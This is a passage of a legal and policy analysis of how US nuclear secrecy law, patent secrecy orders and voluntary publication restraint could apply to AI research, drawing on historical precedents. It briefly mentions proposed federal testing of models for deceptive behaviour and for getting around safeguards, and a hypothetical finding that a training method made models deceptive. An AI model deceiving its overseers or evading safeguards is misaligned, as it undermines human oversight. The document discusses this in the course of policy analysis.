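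If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily block the release of an open-weight model than a paper explaining what the model does. An order against a paper would be a prior restraint, and they expect a court to require proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, Justice Potter Stewart's phrase in the Pentagon Papers case. Publishing an ordinary system card, which might say only that a model did well on some nuclear questions, would rarely come close to causing such damage.

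The clearest limit on Restricted Data is that it covers only nuclear matters, so the Act is irrelevant to almost everything in a safety framework. A new training method is not Restricted Data, however powerful the resulting model, and neither is a cyberattack tool or a method of making a pathogen. The Act's reference to producing energy does not extend to data centres that run on nuclear power, except for restricted information about the reactor itself. Even in the nuclear field, the government has declassified a great deal, including much of what a civilian reactor engineer needs to know.

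The Atomic Energy Act could still interfere with state reporting in unusual cases. If a model gave expert-level help with a nuclear weapon and many people died, the developer would have to file an incident report with California, but it could not lawfully include the restricted answer in a report to officials without the right clearance. The report can be short and general, so a careful lawyer could probably satisfy both laws. Zhang and Henderson raise the larger possibility that the federal Act leaves no room for any state rules about nuclear information. They made this argument about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for critical harms. The argument is weaker against a law like SB 53, which mainly requires companies to describe how they handle risks.

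### Testing models for nuclear information

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic has worked with it since February 2024, according to the company's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Government specialists test Anthropic's models to see whether the models could create or worsen nuclear risks, and have done some of this work in a classified computing environment.

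The public has seen very little of the results. In the same system card, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear evaluations itself and did not publish the NNSA's findings. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gave the company only high-level measurements and guidance. So a system card can leave out nuclear test results because the developer never received them in full. California's law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a developer cannot include details that the government withheld from it.

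In August 2025 Anthropic announced one public product of the partnership, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA had drawn up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's technical staff, and the company used the list to build and test the classifier. On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier was right about 96% of the time, catching roughly 95% of the dangerous prompts and raising no false alarms on the harmless ones. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had started using it on real conversations with Claude.

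These are good numbers for a first version, but they measure the filter, and the public still doesn't know what the model could do without it. Artificial prompts are also weak evidence of how well the filter works against people who disguise their questions. But the arrangement shows that the government can turn secret knowledge into a safeguard without revealing the secret, and that a company can publish how well the safeguard performed.

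A bill in Congress would set up a seven-year programme for this kind of testing. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, reached the House on 27 July 2026. It would have the national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, including deceptive behaviour and ways around safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, then annually until the programme ends.

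KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating Restricted Data. If Congress passed the bill, federal law would recognise that a model can produce Restricted Data, a claim that now rests on academic argument. An aide to one sponsor described the programme as research rather than guardrails. The press release promises to protect trade secrets and mentions no public report, so the bill would give Congress better information, but everyone else might learn nothing new.

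### Could Congress extend the rule to AI itself?

Mark and Scher argue for a statute that would classify AI research. They warn that dangerous research methods could spread to malicious actors or foreign rivals, and say that licensing finished models would not stop the ideas behind them from spreading. They regard the Atomic Energy Act as a workable precedent because it covers research outside the government, including in universities. They accept that no agency has this power over AI today. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance, and classifying a whole field of research would surely qualify.

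Suppose Congress borrowed the Atomic Energy Act's wording and made secret "all data concerning the training of models above a set size", perhaps 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law.

Suppose a university group finds a cheaper way to train language models and writes a paper on it. The group tested the method only on small models, but the largest developers could use it too. Whether the paper "concerns" the training of models above the threshold depends on how broadly that word is read. A broad reading would make it a crime for the group to post the paper. A narrow reading would leave out much of the research that matters, because researchers normally test new methods on small models first. The drafters of the 1946 Act had the same trouble separating basic science from technical information, and they dealt with it by covering both. Doing that with AI would restrict a large part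 of computer science, including papers that researchers around the world have already read and built on. An exemption for published work would remove that absurdity but leave the problem for every new paper.

The definition also fails with an open-weight Chinese model. The weights are a product of training, so it's unclear whether they are "data concerning" it, though the technical report that comes with them plainly is. If the Chinese developer never disclosed how much computation it used, an American reader could not tell whether the report was legal to share. Quist points out that the Atomic Energy Act implicitly covers information from other countries' nuclear programmes. An AI law that copied this rule would forbid American researchers to discuss the report, while their Chinese colleagues could still download and read it. Writing about export controls, the law firm Paul, Weiss similarly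 warns that government action after a model's release may not work if the model is open source.

If a court read "training" literally, most of a system card would stay legal, because test results and safeguards concern what the finished model does. The developer would have to remove the paragraphs on training data and methods, as well as the amount of computation, which determines whether California's law applies. It would also have to stop publishing the summary of training content that the European Union requires. Although a federal statute can override a conflicting state law, it cannot release an American company from its duties in Europe, so the company would have to break one law or leave the European market.

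Congress could write a narrower rule, such as one covering unpublished methods behind models that exceed a dangerous level of capability. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether it exceeds that level. The methods would then become secret because of an official's measurement, as in ordinary classification, where an official decides what is secret. The born-secret rule depends on people recognising a secret when they create it, as physicists usually can when their work concerns atomic weapons. Machine-learning researchers often can't know what their work will make possible.

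A statute would also need regulations. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, then 30 to 60 days for public comments, and up to another 90 days to review the final version. Approval of the forms agencies use to collect information from companies can add up to 208 days. They want Congress to waive these steps for AI. In a war, Congress might not need to, since the usual public comment procedure already exempts military functions and emergencies.

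### Who held the knowledge in 1946

The nuclear rule had a big practical advantage when Congress adopted it, because it largely required the government to keep secret what it already controlled. The government had paid for the Manhattan Project, hired or contracted the people who worked on it, and controlled the factories that made bomb material. The basic physics of fission was public, but the government was already guarding most of the practical knowledge needed to make a weapon.

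Treating AI models as born secret would take information away from companies and researchers who already have it. Private money paid for most frontier models, many of the people who understand them are not American citizens, and much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers. Controlling materials would also be less effective than it is for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher concede that the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower and that ordinary monitoring could be extremely difficult. They treat this as a reason for a strong classification scheme, but it could equally be a reason to expect that a scheme would mostly restrict people who were willing to obey it.

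A statute that stopped a developer from selling or even discussing its main product could also lead to very large claims for compensation, whether or not they succeeded. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under that amendment.

### Access permits as a model for AI companies

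Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954, and the years that followed may be a better guide to what secrecy would mean for AI companies. Private firms could not build reactors without restricted information, so the Atomic Energy Commission created access permits in April 1955. A permit lets a business use certain Restricted Data that stays closed to the public. De La Bruyère (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, presents the 1954 Act as a success because it let private industry develop nuclear technology under central federal oversight.

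The permit system still exists, with strict conditions set out in eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. An applicant must explain how it will use the data. Foreign corporations and individuals who are not American citizens cannot apply. A permit normally lasts two years and covers only civil uses, which excludes weapon designs and Top Secret material. Each employee who handles the data must also get a separate clearance.

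The conditions are strictest for companies that work on separating uranium isotopes. Such a company must send the Energy Department quarterly technical reports and let department staff inspect its equipment and data. It agrees to license its inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. It also agrees not to give unauthorised people any Restricted Data that it receives from the department or develops under the permit. The department can suspend or revoke any permit if it finds this necessary for defence and security.

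An AI version of the permit system could keep existing developers in business. Officials would get regular technical reports and could inspect the work, so developers would report more to the government than any state law now requires. But the permit would also cover a developer's own discoveries. If its safety team found that a training method made models deceptive, the company could tell the Energy Department and perhaps other permit holders, but outside researchers would hear nothing unless an official released the finding. Foreign staff might lose access to their own projects. New companies would need permission, and possibly proof of financial strength, before they could learn what existing developers already knew.

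The nuclear permit rules were still in force on 7 August 2026, according to the eCFR, but they may not last in their present form. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a proposal published in May, would give many of the department's regulations conditional expiry dates. A companion rule set out which ones, and the department's list includes both the permit rules and the rules for classifying nuclear information. The department withdrew the companion rule, but the proposal was still pending in July, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the permit rules expired, companies could lose their procedure for getting access to the information, which would remain secret under the Act.

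### A Manhattan Project for AI

The government could avoid most of these legal problems by building the models itself. Existing classification rules would cover a federal AI project, so the project would need money from Congress but no born-secret statute. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

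Supporters worry most about theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that private labs could not protect their weights and methods from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that the government would eventually have to take charge. If a model could decide a war, it would be strange to guard it less carefully than a fighter jet. Senior officials have begun to talk this way. At a conference in June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most powerful models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, according to Antipov's *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (2026). A central project could also pool chips and engineers now divided among competing companies.

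Mark and Scher point to the nuclear record: nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group or other private organisation having one. They caution that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, which probably explains more of the record than the law on Restricted Data does. By contrast, someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run them.

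The main argument against a Manhattan Project for AI is that China would respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China might sabotage the effort if the United States openly raced for a decisive advantage. Huge data centres are easy to see from space, so the project would be hard to hide even if its methods were secret. The original Manhattan Project was secret too, but the Soviet Union had sources inside it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

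Secrecy can also make the work worse. The Manhattan Project told people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. According to Quist, this caused a significant delay in at least one case, and it allegedly almost led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. AI safety research would be especially vulnerable because it relies on outsiders to find faults that a model's developers have missed. A project could hire some of those outsiders and get them security clearances, but it would have to know in advance whom to ask.

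On balance, the case for much stronger protection of model weights seems good, and much better than the case for a single secret project. Such a project would tend to classify safety results along with everything else, which better security does not require.

Some of the technology industry's fear of classification comes from a story that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* in December 2024. He said Biden administration officials had told him in meetings earlier that year that the government classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He said they had also advised him not to fund AI start-ups, because a few large companies would work closely with the government and dominate the field.

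This is one participant's account. Andreessen did not name the officials on the podcast or produce a record of the meetings, and he was a prominent supporter of Donald Trump by the time he told the story. The remark he described also doesn't match the administration's published policy. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models rather than restricting them at that time. That is the closest thing to an official reply, but someone could still have made the remark in private.

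Andreessen's historical comparison is partly right. American work on controlled fusion was largely secret until 1958, and Quist records later disputes over a private company's fusion research. But the officials Andreessen described could not have made AI secret on their own authority. The Atomic Energy Act gave them no power over mathematics unrelated to nuclear energy, and the ordinary classification rules did not cover private research.

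## How far could patent secrecy orders reach AI research?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a power over private research that it lacks under the classification rules. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret, whatever its subject and whoever funded it. But the government can use this power only after someone applies for a patent. The Act doesn't cover discoveries that a company keeps to itself or publishes without applying, so it reaches much less AI research than its wording suggests.

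A patent application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so governments worry about publishing some applications. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* traces American secrecy orders to the First World War. The orders returned in the Second World War, and Congress then made the system permanent, partly because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have released the inventions still under wartime orders.

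### From application to secrecy order

Suppose an AI company uses its own money to develop a way of training models to find security flaws in software, and applies for a patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first screens the application for national security risks. Twenty-five of its nearly 9,000 examiners do this as a side task, spending little more than two minutes per application, according to a union court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The union was arguing that the office does no significant national security work, so it had reason to make the screening sound minor.

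The screeners use a list of sensitive technologies. The latest version that outsiders can read dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, inflatable boats and solar generators. The government released a 2009 version with almost everything except the headings blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether the list now includes methods of training AI models.

If a patent application looks sensitive, the Patent Office shows it to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another agency that the president has designated. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* lets an agency demand secrecy if the government has a property interest in the invention and publication "might" be detrimental to national security, but for a purely private invention the agency must conclude that publication "would" be detrimental. The Federation of American Scientists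 points out that even the stricter test is a lower bar than the "damage" officials must expect before they classify something.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) lists three types of secrecy order. The first mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries. The second applies to applications that contain classified data and requires the applicant to handle them accordingly. The third is a general order for everything else. If the company's training method drew on no classified material, its application would probably get the first or third type.

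The company can keep arguing with the examiner that its invention deserves a patent, but if the examiner agrees, the application goes no further. The company can also petition for permission to disclose the invention or for an end to the order. The Patent Office sends these petitions to the defence agency for a decision, and the company can then appeal to the secretary of commerce. The office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or allow disclosure. It doesn't accept petitions electronically, and it keeps the secrecy files in a locked vault, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026).

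Anyone who knows about the order and wilfully reveals the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The company could also lose the patent and any right to compensation. An order lasts one year, but the office must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, with no limit on renewals.

In principle, a company can claim compensation from the agency that wanted the secrecy once the Patent Office says it would have approved the application without the order. The agency can negotiate a settlement or pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the company can sue for the rest. But the company would have to prove what it lost on a product it was never allowed to sell. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

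A company cannot avoid a secrecy order by applying abroad first. For an invention made in the United States, it needs a licence to file in another country until its American application has been pending for six months. The Patent Office cannot grant that licence for an invention under a secrecy order without the defence agency's agreement. A company that files abroad without a required licence can lose its American patent.

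### How many orders are there?

The latest confirmed figures are for fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. They come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office data. "Private inventors" here means people and companies that are neither working for the government nor under contract to it.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
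|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders almost tripled in 2024, and the table doesn't list reasons. The Navy sponsored 168 of them, the Air Force 113, and the National Security Agency (NSA) two. The examiners' union told the court that there are about 50 orders a year, which is far too low for 2024. Still, orders affect very few inventions. Squires (2026), the Patent Office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, so even 356 orders would be fewer than one per thousand applications.

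Two 2026 sources give a total of 6,543 orders in force in 2025, but neither the Patent Office nor the federation appears to have published that figure. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, also reports 18 new orders on private inventors, but cites no source. *Inside America's Secrecy Machine* (Rehan, 2026), the sales page for a self-published book, credits the total to Steven Aftergood, who maintains the federation's table. The total is plausible, since 6,471 orders were in force the year before.

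### The wartime clause

Secrecy orders do not need yearly renewal during a war. Under section 181, an order in force or issued while the United States is at war lasts "for the duration of hostilities and one year following cessation of hostilities". An order in force or issued during a national emergency declared by the president lasts "for the duration of the national emergency and six months thereafter".

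The emergency half of this clause has applied before. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and no later president ended it. Secrecy orders therefore stayed in force without annual renewal for more than 25 years. Congress responded to such open-ended emergencies with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that depended on them, effective September 1978. For new emergencies, the act requires the president to specify which statutory powers the government will use before it uses them.

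A government lawyer could argue that the secrecy clause only sets when an order expires and grants no power for the president to specify, but the government's own practice suggests that not every emergency is enough to keep an order in force. The United States has been in at least one declared emergency continuously since the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979. If any emergency were enough, no secrecy order would have needed renewal since then, yet the Patent Office was still describing one-year orders and renewals in November 2025.

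So an emergency declaration over Taiwan would probably not trigger the clause unless the president named section 181 in the declaration or a later executive order. The president could do that in one sentence, without a vote in Congress.

In a declared war, existing orders would stay in force automatically, because the National Emergencies Act doesn't govern the first half of the clause. But Congress last declared war in 1942, and a conflict over Taiwan could easily begin without a declaration. The clause's reference to "hostilities" supports applying it to an undeclared war. However, the highest military court held in 1970 that "time of war", in a provision on trying civilians, meant a war that Congress had formally declared. A president could avoid this argument by declaring an emergency and naming the section.

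The clause only makes orders last longer, by removing the yearly deadline that makes agencies reconsider them. An agency would still have to find that publishing a private invention would be detrimental to national security, although it might do so more readily in wartime. The Patent Office could still lift an order at the agency's request.

### Two orders from 1978

In April 1978, the NSA had the Patent Office impose secrecy orders on two civilian inventions in cryptography. One was a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle hoped to sell cheaply to the public.

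Both inventors protested publicly. Davida's university took up his case, and the government lifted his order in June. Nicolai appealed and went to the press, and he was free of his order by October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. He said the agency's specialists had disagreed about how dangerous Nicolai's scrambler was, and that he had chosen the cautious option.

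No court ruled on either order. Publicity got them lifted faster than a lawsuit would have, and the NSA later began asking cryptographers to submit their papers for voluntary review. An AI developer could also go public, but a company that sells to the Pentagon has more to lose from a public dispute with the government than a university professor did.

### Which AI inventions could an order catch?

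Military uses of AI are the most likely targets. The Navy and Air Force already sponsor orders on the kind of work that would include a better way to recognise submarines from sonar data or coordinate a group of drones. If a contractor developed such an invention with government money, the agency could use the easier "might" test. A frontier developer that takes on more defence research will therefore expose more of its inventions to secrecy orders.

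Chips are the next most exposed to secrecy orders. Rivals can buy a chip and take it apart, so its maker has a good reason to patent the design. An order on a specialised military chip would be unsurprising, but one on a mass-market AI chip would do less for security because buyers could inspect much of the design.

Training methods are harder to restrict before they are published. Google filed its first provisional patent application on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in May 2017 and published the paper in June. If a secrecy order had taken about six months, as Nicolai's did, it would have arrived long after researchers around the world had read the paper. The screener would also have had to recognize, in about two minutes, that a design presented mainly as a way to translate languages would have military importance.

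An early order would be more serious. The company in the example above could not describe its method in a research paper or a system card. The omission would not breach SB 53, which does not require developers to publish training methods. But the technical documentation that the European Union requires must explain how a model was trained, so the company might need an American permit before it could show that part to the AI Office. A researcher elsewhere who found the same method independently, and knew nothing of the order, could publish it.

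The Act doesn't reach most of what makes a frontier model valuable. Companies protect model weights as trade secrets and have no reason to put them in a patent application. They also don't patent safety frameworks or incident reports. A secrecy order could not stop a company from releasing weights it had never tried to patent, unless the weights revealed an invention already under an order. Congress would have to pass a new statute to extend secrecy orders to research that isn't in a patent application.

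Rehan claims that AI patents are already "entering the suppression pipeline", but the page offers no evidence. The federation's table doesn't sort orders by technology, but it does limit how many orders on private inventors could have involved AI. The Patent Office imposed only 76 orders on private inventors between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and none in 2024. Any AI invention placed under a new order in fiscal 2024 therefore came from the government, a contractor or a foreign partner.

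Two developments could bring more AI work before the screeners. In October 2025 the Patent Office changed its internal policies in ways that should make AI patents easier to get, according to Mondaq's *With Patent Enforcement Persistently Uncertain, High-Tech Startups Should Rediscover Trade Secrets*. Interest in secrecy may also grow. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) argues that published patents have become an enormous source of open intelligence, and an agency could use that argument to justify more secrecy orders.

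More secrecy orders would probably make AI companies rely even less on patents, which they already use little. The Mondaq article already advises high-tech start-ups to prefer trade secrets because courts so often strike down their patents. In peacetime, the risk of an order is too small to change many decisions. During a war over Taiwan, a company's lawyers would have to take that risk seriously, since an order could block the patent and any discussion of the invention for years.

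Such a company could keep the discovery secret or publish it before applying for a patent. American law lets inventors apply up to a year after they disclose an invention. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which widened the exceptions for earlier disclosure in 2013, has made secrecy orders less effective. Europe and China are much stricter about earlier disclosure, so a company that publishes first can lose the right to a patent there. A frontier developer worried about competitors would more likely choose secrecy, and the public would then learn less even without a government order.

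### Are secrecy orders constitutional?

A secrecy order on a private inventor is a prior restraint. Nestor says such orders may be unconstitutional and that a particular inventor could have a strong First Amendment case against one. She argues that since the government could not stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, which were its own classified documents, it should be even harder to justify silencing inventors about their own work. The objection is stronger because a defence agency can obtain a secrecy order without going to court, whereas the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop *The Progressive*.

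The government's best answer is that nobody has to apply for a patent. A patent is a valuable monopoly, and the government can reasonably attach a security review to it. Inman similarly said in 1979 that if an individual had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Nestor also concedes that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a restraint, so the Act as a whole may be constitutional even if particular orders are not.

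Nothing in section 181 frees an inventor from a secrecy order if they give up on the patent and would rather publish, which weakens the argument from choice. Inventors also can't easily judge the risk beforehand, because the list of sensitive technologies is secret. A court would probably uphold an order on a new way of guiding missiles. An order on a general training method would be much harder to defend, because most uses of the method would be civilian and the harm from describing it would be uncertain.

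It is difficult to get a court to decide whether secrecy orders violate the First Amendment. Nestor found only two relevant cases in which a plaintiff raised the issue, and in one of them the plaintiff never identified a secrecy order. The other, *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force*, concerned a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government had lifted the order by the time the court ruled in 2015, so the court held that the restriction on speech was a past injury and declined to hear the claim. An agency that fears losing can therefore avoid a ruling by lifting its order.

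If an inventor sues while the order is still in force, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence or end a case that would expose military secrets. It recently used the privilege to defeat a patent and copyright suit over identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. Courts can hear some secrecy cases behind closed doors, but only if doing so poses no serious risk of disclosure.

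Nestor wants Congress to improve these closed hearings and to let inventors challenge an order after it ends. She also wants the government to publish a usable version of its list of sensitive technologies, so AI companies could see whether it includes their training methods. Britain released its own list in 2008 with few redactions.

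## Can the government keep AI research secret by asking?

The government often can, at least for a while. A request needs no statute, contract or patent application, so it can apply to research that the secrecy laws don't cover. Physicists, newspaper editors and cryptographers received such requests in the twentieth century, and most cooperated. In December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography.

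### Nuclear physics, 1939–40

The appeal to nuclear physicists came from a fellow physicist, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian living in New York. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he realised that each split might release neutrons, particles that could split more atoms. This could start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible, and he was afraid that Germany would build one first. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was studying the same question in Paris, and raised the idea of withholding results.

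Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, reporting in March that uranium did release neutrons. Szilard's circle tried again with a more detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to protect their claim to have been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange the manuscripts privately. British physicists were willing to agree. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about similar work.

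On 22 April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg told the German army that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Szilard and his colleagues had already given up on secrecy and let their own papers appear. The agreement required everyone who could do the experiment to join, so a single refusal ended it.

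A second attempt in 1940 worked much better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and ran a committee under the National Research Council that advised authors to hold back the sensitive ones. Nearly all the authors agreed. In January 1941 a Berkeley group submitted its paper on the discovery of plutonium, and the journal did not print it until 1946. By then the Army had long since replaced the voluntary system with formal secrecy.

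The difference was partly that Germany had occupied France. Most physicists outside Germany whose research was relevant to a bomb now worked in Britain or the United States and wanted the same side to win. Their silence may also have hindered Germany's work. Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction, while German physicists tested impure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much that mistake mattered.

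But the missing papers were themselves a clue. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and an American journal printed the result in 1940. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to look for responses. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded, without seeing any secret documents, that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so it's hard to say how much his letter mattered.

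### Newspapers in the Second World War

President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, less than two weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A new war powers statute let the office open mail and read cables that crossed the border. It had no such power over the domestic press, and its director, Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press, did not want any.

In a code issued in January 1942, Price asked newspapers not to publish certain facts, including troop movements, ship positions, details of war production and some weather news, unless an appropriate official released them. Editors who were unsure could call the office for advice. In June 1943 he confidentially asked them not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of materials, such as uranium and heavy water. Including extra materials in the list disguised which ones mattered, but thousands of editors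 also learned from the request that the subject was sensitive.

Compliance with the code was very high, though not perfect. In 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a "forbidden city" at Los Alamos, where the government was designing the bomb, and a radio commentator talked about atom splitting and the plant at Hanford, Washington. Neither revealed enough to expose the project. President Truman ended the code on 15 August 1945, within a day of announcing Japan's surrender.

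The government could also bring criminal charges, but doing so was awkward. After the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* published a story suggesting that the Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. The story could have alerted Japan that its code had been broken. Prosecutors took the case to a grand jury under the Espionage Act, but the Navy would not explain the secret to the jurors, and they declined to indict anyone.

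Voluntary silence also led to deaths. Late in 1944 Japan began sending thousands of balloons carrying bombs across the Pacific, and in January 1945 the Office of Censorship asked the press not to report them. Japan learned very little about where they had landed, which probably helped persuade its commanders to stop. But the silence left people in the western states without warning. On 5 May a woman and five children on an outing near Bly, Oregon, found one of the balloons in the woods, and its bomb exploded and killed them. The government issued a public warning later that month.

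### Cryptography after 1977

Cryptographers were harder to persuade than wartime editors, because the country was at peace and many of them thought the public needed better encryption. The NSA had done almost all cryptography research in the United States until the mid-1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

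In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its cryptography papers and conferences might violate weapons export rules. He wrote as a private member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own. At an IEEE conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two of his students' work in their place, because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily. Nobody was prosecuted. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring private researchers to get a licence before sharing cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

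In January 1979 Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, warned publicly that open discussion of cryptography could damage the agency's ability to read foreign communications and protect American ones. He suggested that the government might need legal power over some publications. The agency had lost public fights over two patent secrecy orders only months earlier.

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education then brought academic and professional bodies together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system instead of a statute. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which would raise any concerns, and authors could ignore the advice. George Davida, whose cipher device had been the subject of one of the 1978 orders, was the only dissenter. Only some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency objected to few of those it saw. The system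 gradually fell out of use.

Companies were easier to influence. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle that described new ciphers. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned for public access to encryption, obtained a copy that had gone out for review and posted it online, and the government took no action against him.

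An earlier secret at IBM lasted much longer and is a closer precedent for December 2026. In 1974, while designing a national encryption standard, IBM researchers found a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the standard against it. After talks with the NSA, the company kept the technique secret because publishing it would have taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries. Two Israeli academics rediscovered it and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994. In the meantime, other designers had built ciphers without knowing about the attack. A Japanese telephone company introduced one of these, FEAL, in 1987, and it proved very vulnerable to the attack.

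When the government used a formal rule, it ended up in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him in writing that he needed an arms export licence. That written answer made it possible for him to sue, which he did in 1995. He won in the trial court and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The litigation still helped to open up publication.

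### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

The events of December 2026 involved two separate discoveries, which much of the early commentary ran together.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers with a new quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind two federal standards for post-quantum cryptography. Today's internet relies heavily on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, the basis of the RSA system. A large quantum computer could solve these problems, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has chosen replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The two standards that the algorithm targets depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

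The company showed its results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before releasing them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. Outside experts could judge the papers for themselves. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that they found the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as currently used.

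The other discovery is still secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. A US official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the warning was not about Anthropic's published work, according to the copy in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had disclosed the discoveries.

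The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. On the same day, in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office, it said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, because adversaries can store encrypted military messages now and read them years later. A weakness may therefore matter to the Pentagon long before anyone can use it to steal from a bank. But the agencies named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms, so banks could not judge how much risk they faced.

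The NSA also listed encryption methods that operators of those networks should remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It didn't say that anyone had broken these methods, and it doesn't approve any of them for those networks anyway.

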